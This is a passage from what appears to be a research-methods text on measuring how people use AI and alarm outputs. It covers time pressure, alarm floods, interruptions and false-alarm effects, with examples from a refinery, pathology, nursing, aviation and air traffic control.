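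These ratings can't replace timing the task, because people can misjudge their own workload, as the controller at Reagan National did. A prompt, correct response also doesn't show that someone was free of stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but they communicated less well and later remembered less of the case. A researcher who timed only the checklist would have missed these effects. Poorer recall also makes later interviews about the most stressful episodes less reliable.

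### The alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, an explosion injured 26 people. A valve had stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid backed up through the plant until it overfilled a drum on the way to the flare and broke the drum's outlet pipe. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists other causes besides the valve, including screens that gave no overview of the process, attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down, and so many alarms that operators responded less effectively.

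HSE's full 1997 investigation report recorded 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Two operators were handling them, so even if they had divided the work perfectly, each would have had 4.7 seconds per alarm. The operator in the chemical plant's observation record spent about four seconds just reading the pump message.

This average overstates the work in one way, because many alarms in an upset come from the same fault and operators can silence several at once. But operators still have to find the few alarms that matter while running the plant.

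Two of the alarm-management guides mentioned earlier now set benchmarks for a single operator. EEMUA 191 treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal running as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. It treats fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset as manageable, and more than 100 as excessive. ISA-18.2 counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an *alarm flood*. Milford Haven's final rate was about 257 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly 130 for each operator.

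The benchmarks measure how many alarms occur but not how much work each one causes. An operator can easily handle six alarms in ten minutes if each takes 20 seconds, but can't if each requires a ten-minute trip to a pump. A plant that adds an AI model therefore has to estimate both how many new warnings there will be and how much checking they will require. Alarm rationalisation removes needless alarms, but a team that reviews alarms one at a time can easily overlook the possibility that 40 sensible ones will all go off together.

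Floods also make refusals harder to interpret, because the log looks the same whether an operator distrusted the bearing model or had 30 other alarms to deal with. The researcher should therefore record, for every decision episode, how many outputs the user received from all systems in the previous ten minutes. If operators act on half the bearing warnings in quiet periods and almost none during floods, distrust of the model can't fully explain the refusals.

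### Experiments with a countdown

When the output is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves people by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 60, and she changes her answer to 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A score of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the AI's figure. She would score 1.5 if she went past it to 70, and −0.5 if she moved away from it to 30. The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate.

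In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimates shown. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

To keep every score between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the formula. It divides the distance between a person's first and final answers by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final answer to the advice. On this measure, average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). But the variant ignores direction, so the pathologist who moved away from the advice to 30 would score 0.25, as if she had partly followed it. Someone who gave a different answer two weeks later for unrelated reasons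 could also appear to have taken advice. A statistical model of the final answers, which did account for direction, supported the result. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been reasonable, because the pathologists' own estimates were worse when they had to hurry. Without AI, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, it increased the error from 11.7 to 12.2.

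One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold could mislead a doctor. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often pathologists moved from the right side to the wrong side in line with a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), and the researchers conclude that time pressure made such mistakes more severe. The evidence for this is weak, because the errors varied widely within each small group and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

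*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect of time pressure on copying bad advice. Lay people chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Participants under pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien, turned red at zero and kept running.

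In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers. Accuracy below is an average score, counting a second-best medicine as half a mark. "Copied" is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their answer.

| | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Copied, no timers | Copied, timers |
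|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

People who saw the advice with the puzzle nearly halved their time. They copied much more of the bad advice but lost little accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Relying on a sepsis alarm in the same way would reduce accuracy much more if the alarm were true only one time in seven.

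An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase in copying (51 against 56 per cent). Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with a timer, people kept up much the same pace without one, so the untimed blocks were not a fair comparison. The pathologists also worked under both conditions, in random order. If they kept up their pace too, the study underestimated the effect of the countdown. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants, and pathologists are harder to recruit than the online volunteers in the alien-treatment task.

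### Why pressure can work in either direction

Other experiments have found that people rely less on a system when they are short of time. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits increased reliance on automation and another in which they reduced it. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. But Hou and colleagues, summarising research on the same question, write that people are less likely to follow advice blindly if they have enough time after receiving it, which would mean that having less time makes them follow it more.

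A likely reason for the disagreement is that using an AI output saves time in some tasks and takes extra time in others. The pathologists had to enter a figure for every image, and accepting the AI's was quicker than working out their own. People who have already answered can save time by keeping their answer instead of reading the advice and reconsidering. An alarm is often more like the second case, because the user can ignore it and carry on with other work. Hou and colleagues also report that emergency clinicians often disregard tools they find cumbersome or slow.

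The calculation for the nurse in the previous section gives a more exact prediction, that time pressure would make her follow a poor alarm less and a good one more. Suppose time pressure raises the number of points she loses by checking from 1 to 4. That was enough to make ignoring the alarm her best choice when it was true 14 per cent of the time. If the alarm were true 70 per cent of the time, she would still do best to check if she lost 1 point by doing so, but at 4 points she should act without checking.

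This assumes that time pressure affects only how hard it is to check the output. Acting also takes time, and a busy nurse may put off responding even to a correct alarm if the response takes long. Before running an experiment, a researcher can measure how long people take to read the output, check it, act on it and decide without it. If accepting the output is the quickest way to finish, pressure will probably make people follow it more often. If ignoring it is quickest, pressure will probably make them follow it less often, unless they have good reason to think it is right.

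### Building pressure from workload

A countdown gives every case the same short time. In a clinic with a full waiting room, a doctor can spend 20 seconds on one patient's result and ten minutes on another's, which leaves less time for later patients. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases, not from a clock on each one. They could have come closer to this kind of pressure by giving participants 100 seconds for ten images. The average would still have been ten seconds, but a pathologist could have hurried through the easy images to spend longer on one where she doubted the AI. Swaroop and colleagues' session timer partly created this pressure by pushing people to treat as many aliens as they could, but the study also used the 60-second timer for each alien.

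A plant upset has a deadline, such as the moment a drum will overflow, but operators aren't shown a clock. Working out how long they have is part of their job, and an experiment that displays the remaining time removes that part of the task. A countdown is a reasonable substitute when the real system also shows a deadline for each case.

To create time pressure through workload, the researcher first uses logs and observations to find out how often tasks arrive on busy and quiet shifts and how long each takes. Suppose a start-up needs an adjustment every two minutes. Adjustments that take 40 seconds each occupy a third of the operator's time, and adjustments that take 100 seconds each occupy five-sixths. In a simulator, the researcher can randomly assign operators to one of these workloads and send both groups the same bearing warnings. She should score the start-up as well as the response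 to the warnings, because an operator who checks the pump may have let the reactor drift. If the adjustments also interrupt operators' checks, the analysis has to separate the effect of interruptions from the effect of workload.

A pilot run can show whether the load is realistic. Time-demand ratings should be close to those operators give after a busy shift, and the number of tasks waiting at any moment should be close to the number during one. Slow workers will build up a longer queue than fast ones, so the researcher should record the queue's length when each warning arrives.

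Varying workload gives the researcher less control than a countdown, because participants decide how to divide their time among the outputs. If they spend two minutes on warnings they find suspicious and five seconds on the rest, comparing long reviews with short ones will confuse the effect of time with the effect of suspicion. The fair comparison is between the high-workload and low-workload groups, because the researcher decided who was in each.

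## Measuring interruptions and competing work

When the bearing warning sounds during a start-up, it interrupts the operator's valve adjustments, and a tanker driver who calls from the gate two minutes later interrupts her response to the warning. Researchers have to measure these two effects separately because a design can do well on one and badly on the other. If the message covers the screen until she clicks on it, she will almost certainly notice it, but she may spoil the start-up. A small yellow symbol won't disturb the start-up, but she may forget it as soon as the phone rings.

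A researcher can measure how a warning affects other work by examining that work. If the operator was adjusting a valve when the warning appeared, the researcher can time how long the operator takes to return to it and count any adjustments the operator skips. Other work can also affect the response to a warning. If a call interrupts that response, the researcher records whether the operator returns to the warning afterward.

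A NASA article, *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, reports that airline crews mostly handle several tasks well, but one of their more common errors is to become absorbed in one task and neglect the others. In 1972, the crew of an L-1011 airliner was preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that somebody had accidentally disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft crashed. A researcher who scored only the crew's response to the light would have rated them attentive despite this lapse.

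### Why people forget an acknowledged alert

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain how people lose track of a task they have set aside. They argue that people keep their goals in ordinary memory, where unfinished tasks fade like anything else. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. The activation *m* of a goal is

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

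where *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and *T* is the time since she formed it, here in seconds. Activation climbs while she concentrates on the goal. Once she turns to something else, *T* keeps growing and *n* hardly changes, so activation falls.

Suppose the operator thinks about the pump warning for two seconds before the phone rings. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can retrieve a goal ten times a second, so *n* is 20. Ten minutes later, the warning's activation is ln(20/√600), or −0.2. If she formed the goal of opening the gate only 30 seconds ago and thought about it for one second, that goal's activation is ln(10/√30), or 0.6. The gate is now more likely to come to mind, although she gave the pump twice as much thought. The model also includes random variation, so the pump could still come to mind first. Altmann and Trafton tested the model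 on a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, in which a new goal arises about every seven seconds. The calculation therefore illustrates how forgetting works but can't predict how many minutes an operator will remember a warning.

According to the model, a reminder can bring back a faded goal only if the person connected the two before setting the goal aside and then comes across the reminder again. The operator in the observation record wrote "P3, listen, 03:00" on a paper pad, which met both conditions. A message that disappears when she presses "acknowledge" can't remind her later. Leaving the message in a list of 40 acknowledged alarms may not help much either, because a reminder works less well when it is connected to many goals.

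Altmann and Trafton call the time between the first sign of an interruption and the interruption itself the *interruption lag*. While the phone is ringing, for example, the operator can finish an adjustment or write a note. Altmann and Trafton suggest training people to use this time to find a reminder of the task they are leaving. A researcher could test this by varying how long the phone rings or whether the acknowledged warning stays on the screen.

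Laboratory experiments support parts of this account. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving a similar puzzle and found that they took longer to resume when the interruption was longer or more complex. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, collected data on more than 13,000 interruptions and found that people sped up gradually over about the first ten responses afterwards, or roughly 15 seconds. A researcher who times only the first action will therefore miss part of the delay.

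Even very short interruptions can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), people had to keep their place in a series of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase. A study of a start-up procedure should therefore count steps done out of order separately from steps done badly.

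Interruptions can also affect a half-made decision. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* suggests that people who return to a decision remember only some of the information they had gathered. An operator who had seen that the bearing temperature was flat might therefore come back from a phone call and decide without using that fact.

*A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) has since extended the account to remembering to do something later, as the operator must when she silences a warning and intends to check the pump after the call. Trafton and Harrison fitted their model to data from a classic laboratory experiment, so it is still unclear how well it describes a night shift.

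### What to record

The researcher needs to record details of each interruption near an output as well as count them. *Checklist interruption and resumption*, a study of 14 crews in a flight simulator, found that the length of interruptions, rather than the number, mattered to how crews performed their checklists. The following fields cover the main details, with invented entries from the plant.

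| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether the output interrupted other work or other work interrupted the response | A call interrupted the response to the bearing warning |
| Source | A colleague, a phone, a radio, another alarm | Tanker driver, by phone |
| Length | When the first sign, the interruption and its end occurred | Rang for 6 seconds, lasted 3 minutes |
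| Point in the task | Before reading, before checking, during the check, before acting | After she acknowledged the warning, before she opened the temperature trend |
| Reminder | What remained to prompt a return | None: the message had cleared and she had written nothing down |
| Usefulness | Whether the interruption brought information that bore on the output | No |
| Resumption | Whether and when she returned to the first task, and what prompted her | 24 minutes later, when the field operator mentioned pump 3 |

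Observers also have to agree on what counts as an interruption. If a colleague says good morning and the operator answers without looking up from the valve display, one observer may record it and another may not. A simple rule is to count an event only if the operator stops what she is doing.

Latorella's *Investigating Interruptions* (1999) names five ways people respond to an interruption. In *oblivious dismissal*, the person never notices it. In *unintentional dismissal*, they notice it but misunderstand its importance, and in *intentional dismissal*, they decide not to deal with it. In *preemptive integration*, they drop their current work and deal with the interruption immediately. In *intentional integration*, they consider both tasks and decide how to fit them together.

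An operator who plans to check the pump after a phone call and then forgets has chosen intentional integration, but she does no more about the warning than if she had dismissed it. Researchers should therefore record the initial choice and the eventual result separately.

### Methods for recording interruptions

In timed observation, the observer carries a tablet with a button for each category, and the software records the time of each press. This gives more exact times than handwritten notes but leaves the observer less attention for what people say, so the method works best after contextual inquiry has shown which categories matter.

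Existing logs can cover many more shifts. The researcher synchronises the times in the phone, radio and alarm records and lists everything that arrived in the ten minutes after each warning. The logs won't record a colleague who comes to the door. They can also make calls appear to slow responses even when they have no effect, because a longer response leaves more time for a call to arrive. If calls arrive at random, on average once every ten minutes, an operator who deals with a warning in one minute has about a 10 per cent chance of receiving a call in that time, and one who takes 12 minutes has about a 70 per cent chance.

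To avoid this error, the researcher can choose a fixed point, such as one minute after the acknowledgement, and keep only the warnings that operators had not dealt with by that point. She then compares what happened next when a call had arrived during that minute with what happened when none had.

Eye tracking, which uses cameras to record where a person looks, can fill some of the gaps in the log. In a simulator, it can show whether the operator looked at the warning before silencing it, how soon she looked back at the valve display, and whether she glanced at the alarm list after a call. But an operator can look at a message while thinking about the tanker, so the researcher still has to ask what she understood.

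A *secondary task* measures how much attention the main work leaves spare. For instance, the operator might press a button whenever a small lamp lights up. If she is slow or misses the lamp just before a bearing warning, she probably had little attention to give the warning. The lamp is also an interruption, so the researcher should run some sessions without it to see how much it changes the work.

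### Do interruptions cause errors?

The best-known evidence from live work is *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2010), a study of hospital nurses giving medicines without AI. Observers watched 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals for 505 hours as they prepared and gave 4,271 medicines, and recorded interruptions and procedural failures, such as poor hygiene. The researchers found clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, by comparing the observations with patients' medication charts.

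Nurses were interrupted at least once while giving 53 per cent of the medicines. Each interruption was associated with a 12.1 per cent increase in procedural failures and a 12.7 per cent increase in clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3 per cent with no interruptions and 4.7 per cent with four.

| | No interruptions | Three interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one procedural failure | 69.6% | 84.6% |
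| At least one clinical error | 25.3% | 38.9% |

The link between interruptions and clinical errors is less clear when all the interrupted cases are grouped together. Based on the published counts, nurses made a clinical error with 24.7 per cent of medicines when they were interrupted at least once, compared with 25.3 per cent when they were not. The higher rate in the table comes from about 175 medicines with three interruptions. Procedural failures, however, were more common across all the interrupted cases (78.6 per cent). One interruption may therefore have made little difference to clinical errors, or nurses may have been interrupted more often with medicines that were easier to get right.

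Interruptions and errors can also increase together without one causing the other. On a busy morning, a nurse has more interruptions and less time to check a dose. A complicated medicine has more steps to get wrong and takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions. Westbrook and colleagues found that the link between interruptions and clinical errors did not depend on the characteristics of the hospital or nurse, but this doesn't rule out workload, which can change for the same nurse within a morning.

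Interruptions can also be useful. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, point out that people in important jobs often have to monitor changing conditions, work with others and supervise automatic systems, and so may need interruptions to do the job well. A field operator who radios that pump 3 is grinding interrupts the start-up, but also gives the operator running it a good reason to believe the warning. A plant that blocked all calls during start-ups would lose this information.

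Researchers can separate the effect of an interruption from that of a busy period by deciding when interruptions happen. Latorella did this with 14 airline pilots in a NASA simulator. While they flew approaches, they received air traffic control instructions, such as an order to change altitude or runway, at planned points in their procedures. Interruptions affected their performance, and four features of the situation made a significant difference:

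- whether the interruption was spoken or visual
- how deeply it cut into a procedure
- how closely the tasks on either side of it were linked
- how much stress the pilots were under

A fifth feature, the similarity between the interruption and the interrupted task, had no significant effect, though 14 pilots are too few to rule out an effect. Pilots have much less freedom to reject a controller's instruction than operators have to reject an AI warning. The experiment is therefore more useful for deciding when and how to deliver a warning than for predicting whether people will believe it.

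On a live ward, a researcher could hold non-urgent calls during randomly chosen medicine rounds. If nurses made fewer errors on those rounds, interruptions must have caused some of the errors on the other rounds, because random choice would spread busy mornings across both groups. The researcher would also have to count any harm from delaying the calls. Where random assignment is impossible, the researcher can compare each nurse's interrupted and uninterrupted work at similar workloads, measured just before the interruption, but the occasions will still differ in some ways.

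### Waiting for a break in the work

If an interruption does more harm in the middle of a task, a system could hold its message until the task is finished. Adamczyk and Bailey found in *If Not Now, When?* (2004) that the timing of messages during ordinary computer tasks affected people's emotional state. The evidence on performance is mixed. Altmann and Trafton cite one experiment in which people did better on their main task when they could control the timing of interruptions, and another in which control made no difference. They suggest that people in the second experiment may have found ways to work around the interruptions, which would have hidden any benefit of control.

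It is easy to estimate how long a pump warning would have to wait. If a start-up needs a 40-second adjustment every two minutes, a third of warnings will arrive during one. Holding those until the adjustment is finished would delay them by 20 seconds on average and at most 40. That hardly matters for a bearing that may last another 45 minutes, but a similar delay to the conflict alert at Reagan National could have used up all the time the controller had.

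The interviews in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* led to a similar principle for hospital alerts, that how much an alert interrupts should depend on how critical the problem is and on what else the user has to do. This principle is harder to apply on a ward than in a control room, because software can detect when an operator is moving a valve but not when a doctor is giving a family bad news.

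To test a delay in the simulator, the researcher could show a random half of the warnings immediately and hold the rest until the next break. She would need to record both when the model produced each warning and when it appeared. If she timed responses only from when the warning appeared, she would leave out the wait and make the held warnings look better than they were.

### Pop-ups and passive displays

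Designers often have to choose between a pop-up that demands a response and a passive display that users can check when they like. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared the two in a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the estimate was 2 per cent or higher, the computer randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. One showed the clinician a pop-up and an icon beside the patient's details. The other showed only the icon, and the clinician could open the same message by moving the pointer over it.

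| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Chose to assess and documented it | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up led more clinicians to say they would assess the patient. But 58 of the 121 who said so left no record of an assessment. Some may have started the consultation and forgotten, as the memory-for-goals account predicts. Others may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, or clicked "yes" to clear the screen. The records don't show which of these happened.

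Two features of the design affect how far the results apply elsewhere. Walsh and colleagues obtained permission not to ask for consent, because asking might have prompted clinicians to assess suicide risk, and this kept the visits closer to normal practice. But they randomised individual visits rather than clinicians, so the same doctor could see a pop-up for one patient and only an icon for the next. Doctors used to pop-ups might have taken the absence of one to mean the patient was at low risk, which would make the icon look less effective than it would be on its own. Assigning each doctor to a single display would avoid this.

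The trial's outcomes included assessments, later suicidal thoughts and attempts, and emergency care, but not what clinicians left out of the visit to deal with the pop-up. The trial recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group in the following 30 days, so it could not show whether the extra assessments prevented harm.

*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) found a smaller but still large difference with an alert about antibiotics for sinusitis. The researchers first ran the alert silently, and when they turned on the pop-up, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7 to 30 per cent. Other changes over time can distort a before-and-after comparison, so they also tracked how often patients received advice on relieving symptoms, which the pop-up was not meant to affect.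 That rate changed little (66 against 71 per cent), so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation.

Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the sinusitis alert. If all 3,037 pop-ups had taken that long, they would have used about six hours of clinicians' time in total. That seems a small amount of time for better prescribing, but even shorter interruptions tripled sequence errors in the laboratory. An alert about the prescription a doctor is already writing may be less disruptive than an unrelated one, but we can't tell from how long doctors take to dismiss it. Researchers would have to check whether doctors who saw the pop-up were more likely to leave out a later step, such as ordering a test they had already decided on.

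## Tracing what users have learned from earlier outputs

Two equally busy operators may respond differently to a sixth warning about pump 3 because one watched mechanics open the housing after each of the first five and the other only heard about it secondhand. To explain a response, a researcher therefore has to find out what the person has learned from earlier outputs. Laboratory experiments suggest that false alarms and misses lead users to form different habits, although a field study of air traffic controllers did not find the habit most people would expect.

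### False alarms and misses in drone control

If Meyer is right about compliance and reliance, people should respond more slowly to an alarm after many false alarms, and check the equipment more often when no alarm sounds if the alarm has missed many problems.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this with 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, looked for small camouflaged objects on the way and watched a set of gauges for faults, which occurred ten times. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated 60 per cent reliable. One alarm gave three false alarms and missed one fault, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three faults. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

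The detection and response figures below are for faults that occurred while the pilot was busy inspecting a target. The last column covers quieter periods.

| Alarm | Faults detected | Time to respond | Time from alarm to first look at gauges | Share of looking time spent on gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | – | 13.0% |
| Always right | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s | 5.7% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s | 11.3% |
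| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4.0 s | 18.6% |

Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges promptly when it sounded but also kept looking when it was silent, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone system took four times as long to look. They then waited about seven more seconds before responding, presumably to make sure the fault was real. When pilots were not busy, all four groups detected every fault, so a test without competing work would not have revealed the problem.

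Unexpectedly, false alarms seemed to have reduced reliance as well as compliance. Pilots who had mostly false alarms, and only one missed fault, spent twice as much time watching the gauges in quiet periods as those with the perfect alarm. But each pilot had experienced only a few errors, and earlier drone experiments had been too small to settle the question.

Dixon and colleagues reported a stronger test in a 2007 journal article. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. After practice, each student completed 80 half-minute trials, half of which contained a fault. For one group, the alarm caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms. For another, the alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. As before, a third group had a perfect alarm and a fourth had no alarm.

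Misses affected only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds), while students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds. The false-alarm group also did worse at the joystick task than the perfect-alarm group before any alarm had sounded, even though their alarm never missed a fault, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Overall, they detected faults less accurately than students who had no alarm.

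Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the whole system. They also suggest that students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. That is quite likely, because an alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that false alarms can disturb people even while the system is silent, but weaker evidence that distrust is the reason.

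It also added false alarms without removing any misses, whereas lowering an alarm's threshold usually adds false alarms and reduces misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied this trade-off with an alert for nearby aircraft. In their first experiment, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold produced four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alert but did better at the flying task. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, and the first had only 12 student pilots. Still, a researcher who finds that compliance has fallen should check what happened to misses and to the user's other work before calling the new setting worse.

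### Matching the response rate to the alarm

People may also learn roughly how often an alarm is true and respond about that often, which psychologists call *probability matching*. In an experiment with alarms of differing reliability, reported by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in 1995, about nine in ten participants did this. When three-quarters of alarms were true, for example, they responded to about three-quarters of them. Most of the other participants responded to all the alarms or to none.

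Matching is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true warnings from false ones. Suppose the bearing model issues 100 warnings, of which 20 are true, and she acts on 20 chosen at random. She can expect to act on four true warnings and 16 false ones. By the threshold calculation given earlier, she should treat all 100 alike, because each has the same chance of being true.

But the operator may be able to tell them apart. If she acts on the 20 warnings that arrive with a rising temperature or a strange noise, the same response rate could be sensible. The researcher therefore needs to know which warnings she acted on and what else she could see at the time.

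A group can also appear to match on average when none of its members does. Schuler and Yang's average, for example, combined students with opposite habits. Researchers have to calculate each person's response rates before they can say what that person has learned.

### Conflict alerts in American air traffic control

A loss of compliance after false alarms is often called the *cry-wolf effect*. Wickens, Rice and colleagues note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) that it has been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions. They wanted to know whether air traffic controllers, who receive many false conflict alerts, show it in their ordinary work.

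The conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports on 497 alerts at five American facilities. The researchers used radar tracks to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. Of the alerts, 47 per cent were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that came too close. Controllers often acted before the alert began.

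That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. Watching traffic is a controller's main job, while monitoring the gauges was a side task for the drone pilots. The controller at Reagan National remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan. A controller can usually check an alert by glancing at a display she is already using, and a false alert may concern two aircraft she was watching anyway. She also has far more to lose by ignoring a true alert than a student in an experiment does.

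The same finding limits what the study can show, because if a controller has already turned an aircraft when the alert starts, there is no response to measure. The results are therefore reassuring about conflicts that controllers can see coming, but they are weaker evidence of whether controllers would respond promptly to an alert about a conflict they had overlooked, which is when the alert matters most.

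Comparing facilities has a weakness too, because it could hide a cry-wolf effect. A facility with more false alerts may have busier or more complicated traffic, which may make its controllers more attentive. Five facilities are too few to separate the effects of traffic and false alerts. A stronger study would follow the same controllers before and after a change in the alert's threshold.

A count of unanswered alerts is not enough to show whether false alarms have taught users to ignore alerts, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which covers three kinds of alert at several types of facility, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict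 alerts at centres handling high-altitude traffic were nuisances, along with 44 per cent of those nearer airports. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. The estimates therefore cannot be used to test for a cry-wolf effect, because a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance.

The American result also does not apply to every rate of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace and judged 313 false. Two true alerts in 11 months are too few to measure how reliably controllers there respond to true ones.

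The cry-wolf effect probably depends largely on how closely the user of an AI system follows the situation without the system. An operator who cannot see a bearing wear out and spends most of her shift on other things is more like the drone pilots, while a nurse who receives an alert about a patient she has been sitting beside is more like the controllers. It is reasonable to expect a stronger effect for the operator, although neither set of studies tested an AI model.

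### Alert fatigue among junior doctors

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* that some researchers attribute alert fatigue to having too many alerts and others to seeing the same alert repeatedly. If overload is the cause, doctors' attention should recover on a quiet shift, whereas repetition would lead them to keep dismissing a familiar alert even when they have time to read it. Logging each doctor's workload and previous encounters with an alert could help researchers distinguish the two explanations.

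Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025. Many said they had read an alert carefully at first, sometimes anxiously, but later recognised it from its title or layout and closed it. One said he no longer knew which drugs a familiar alert mentioned, only that it wasn't relevant to him. Some had started reading alerts again after making a mistake or changing jobs, but the old habit tended to return. A researcher who measures responses just after an incident may therefore record a temporary improvement.

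The doctors often did not think of closing a familiar alert as fatigue. Alerts that took effort to understand were more likely to tire them, and a few doctors stopped trying to understand them. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times cannot measure alert fatigue on their own, because a quick dismissal may come from inattention or skilled recognition. A slow response can come from careful thought or a badly written message.

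After many irrelevant alerts, some doctors also became suspicious of alerts in general. New doctors asked senior colleagues how to respond to alerts, or watched them complain and click past them, so they could pick up the habit of dismissing an alert before they had much experience of it.

All these alerts were apparently rule-based. Newton and colleagues suggest that AI alerts might be more relevant, but might also be harder to interpret or lead doctors to accept them automatically. The interviews cannot show which of these will happen. The researchers also had no observations or system logs, so they could not identify alerts that doctors never noticed.

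### Reconstructing one person's history

A system's overall accuracy can differ greatly from the accuracy one user has experienced. The following invented records cover two operators at the chemical plant over the same winter.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings displayed on her shifts | 9 | 4 |
| True, according to maintenance records | 2 | 1 |
| Warnings whose outcome she learned | 5 | 4 |
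| True, as far as she knows | 0 | 1 |
| Heard from colleagues | Somebody stopped the line for nothing | The same story, and praise from a supervisor for catching a worn bearing |
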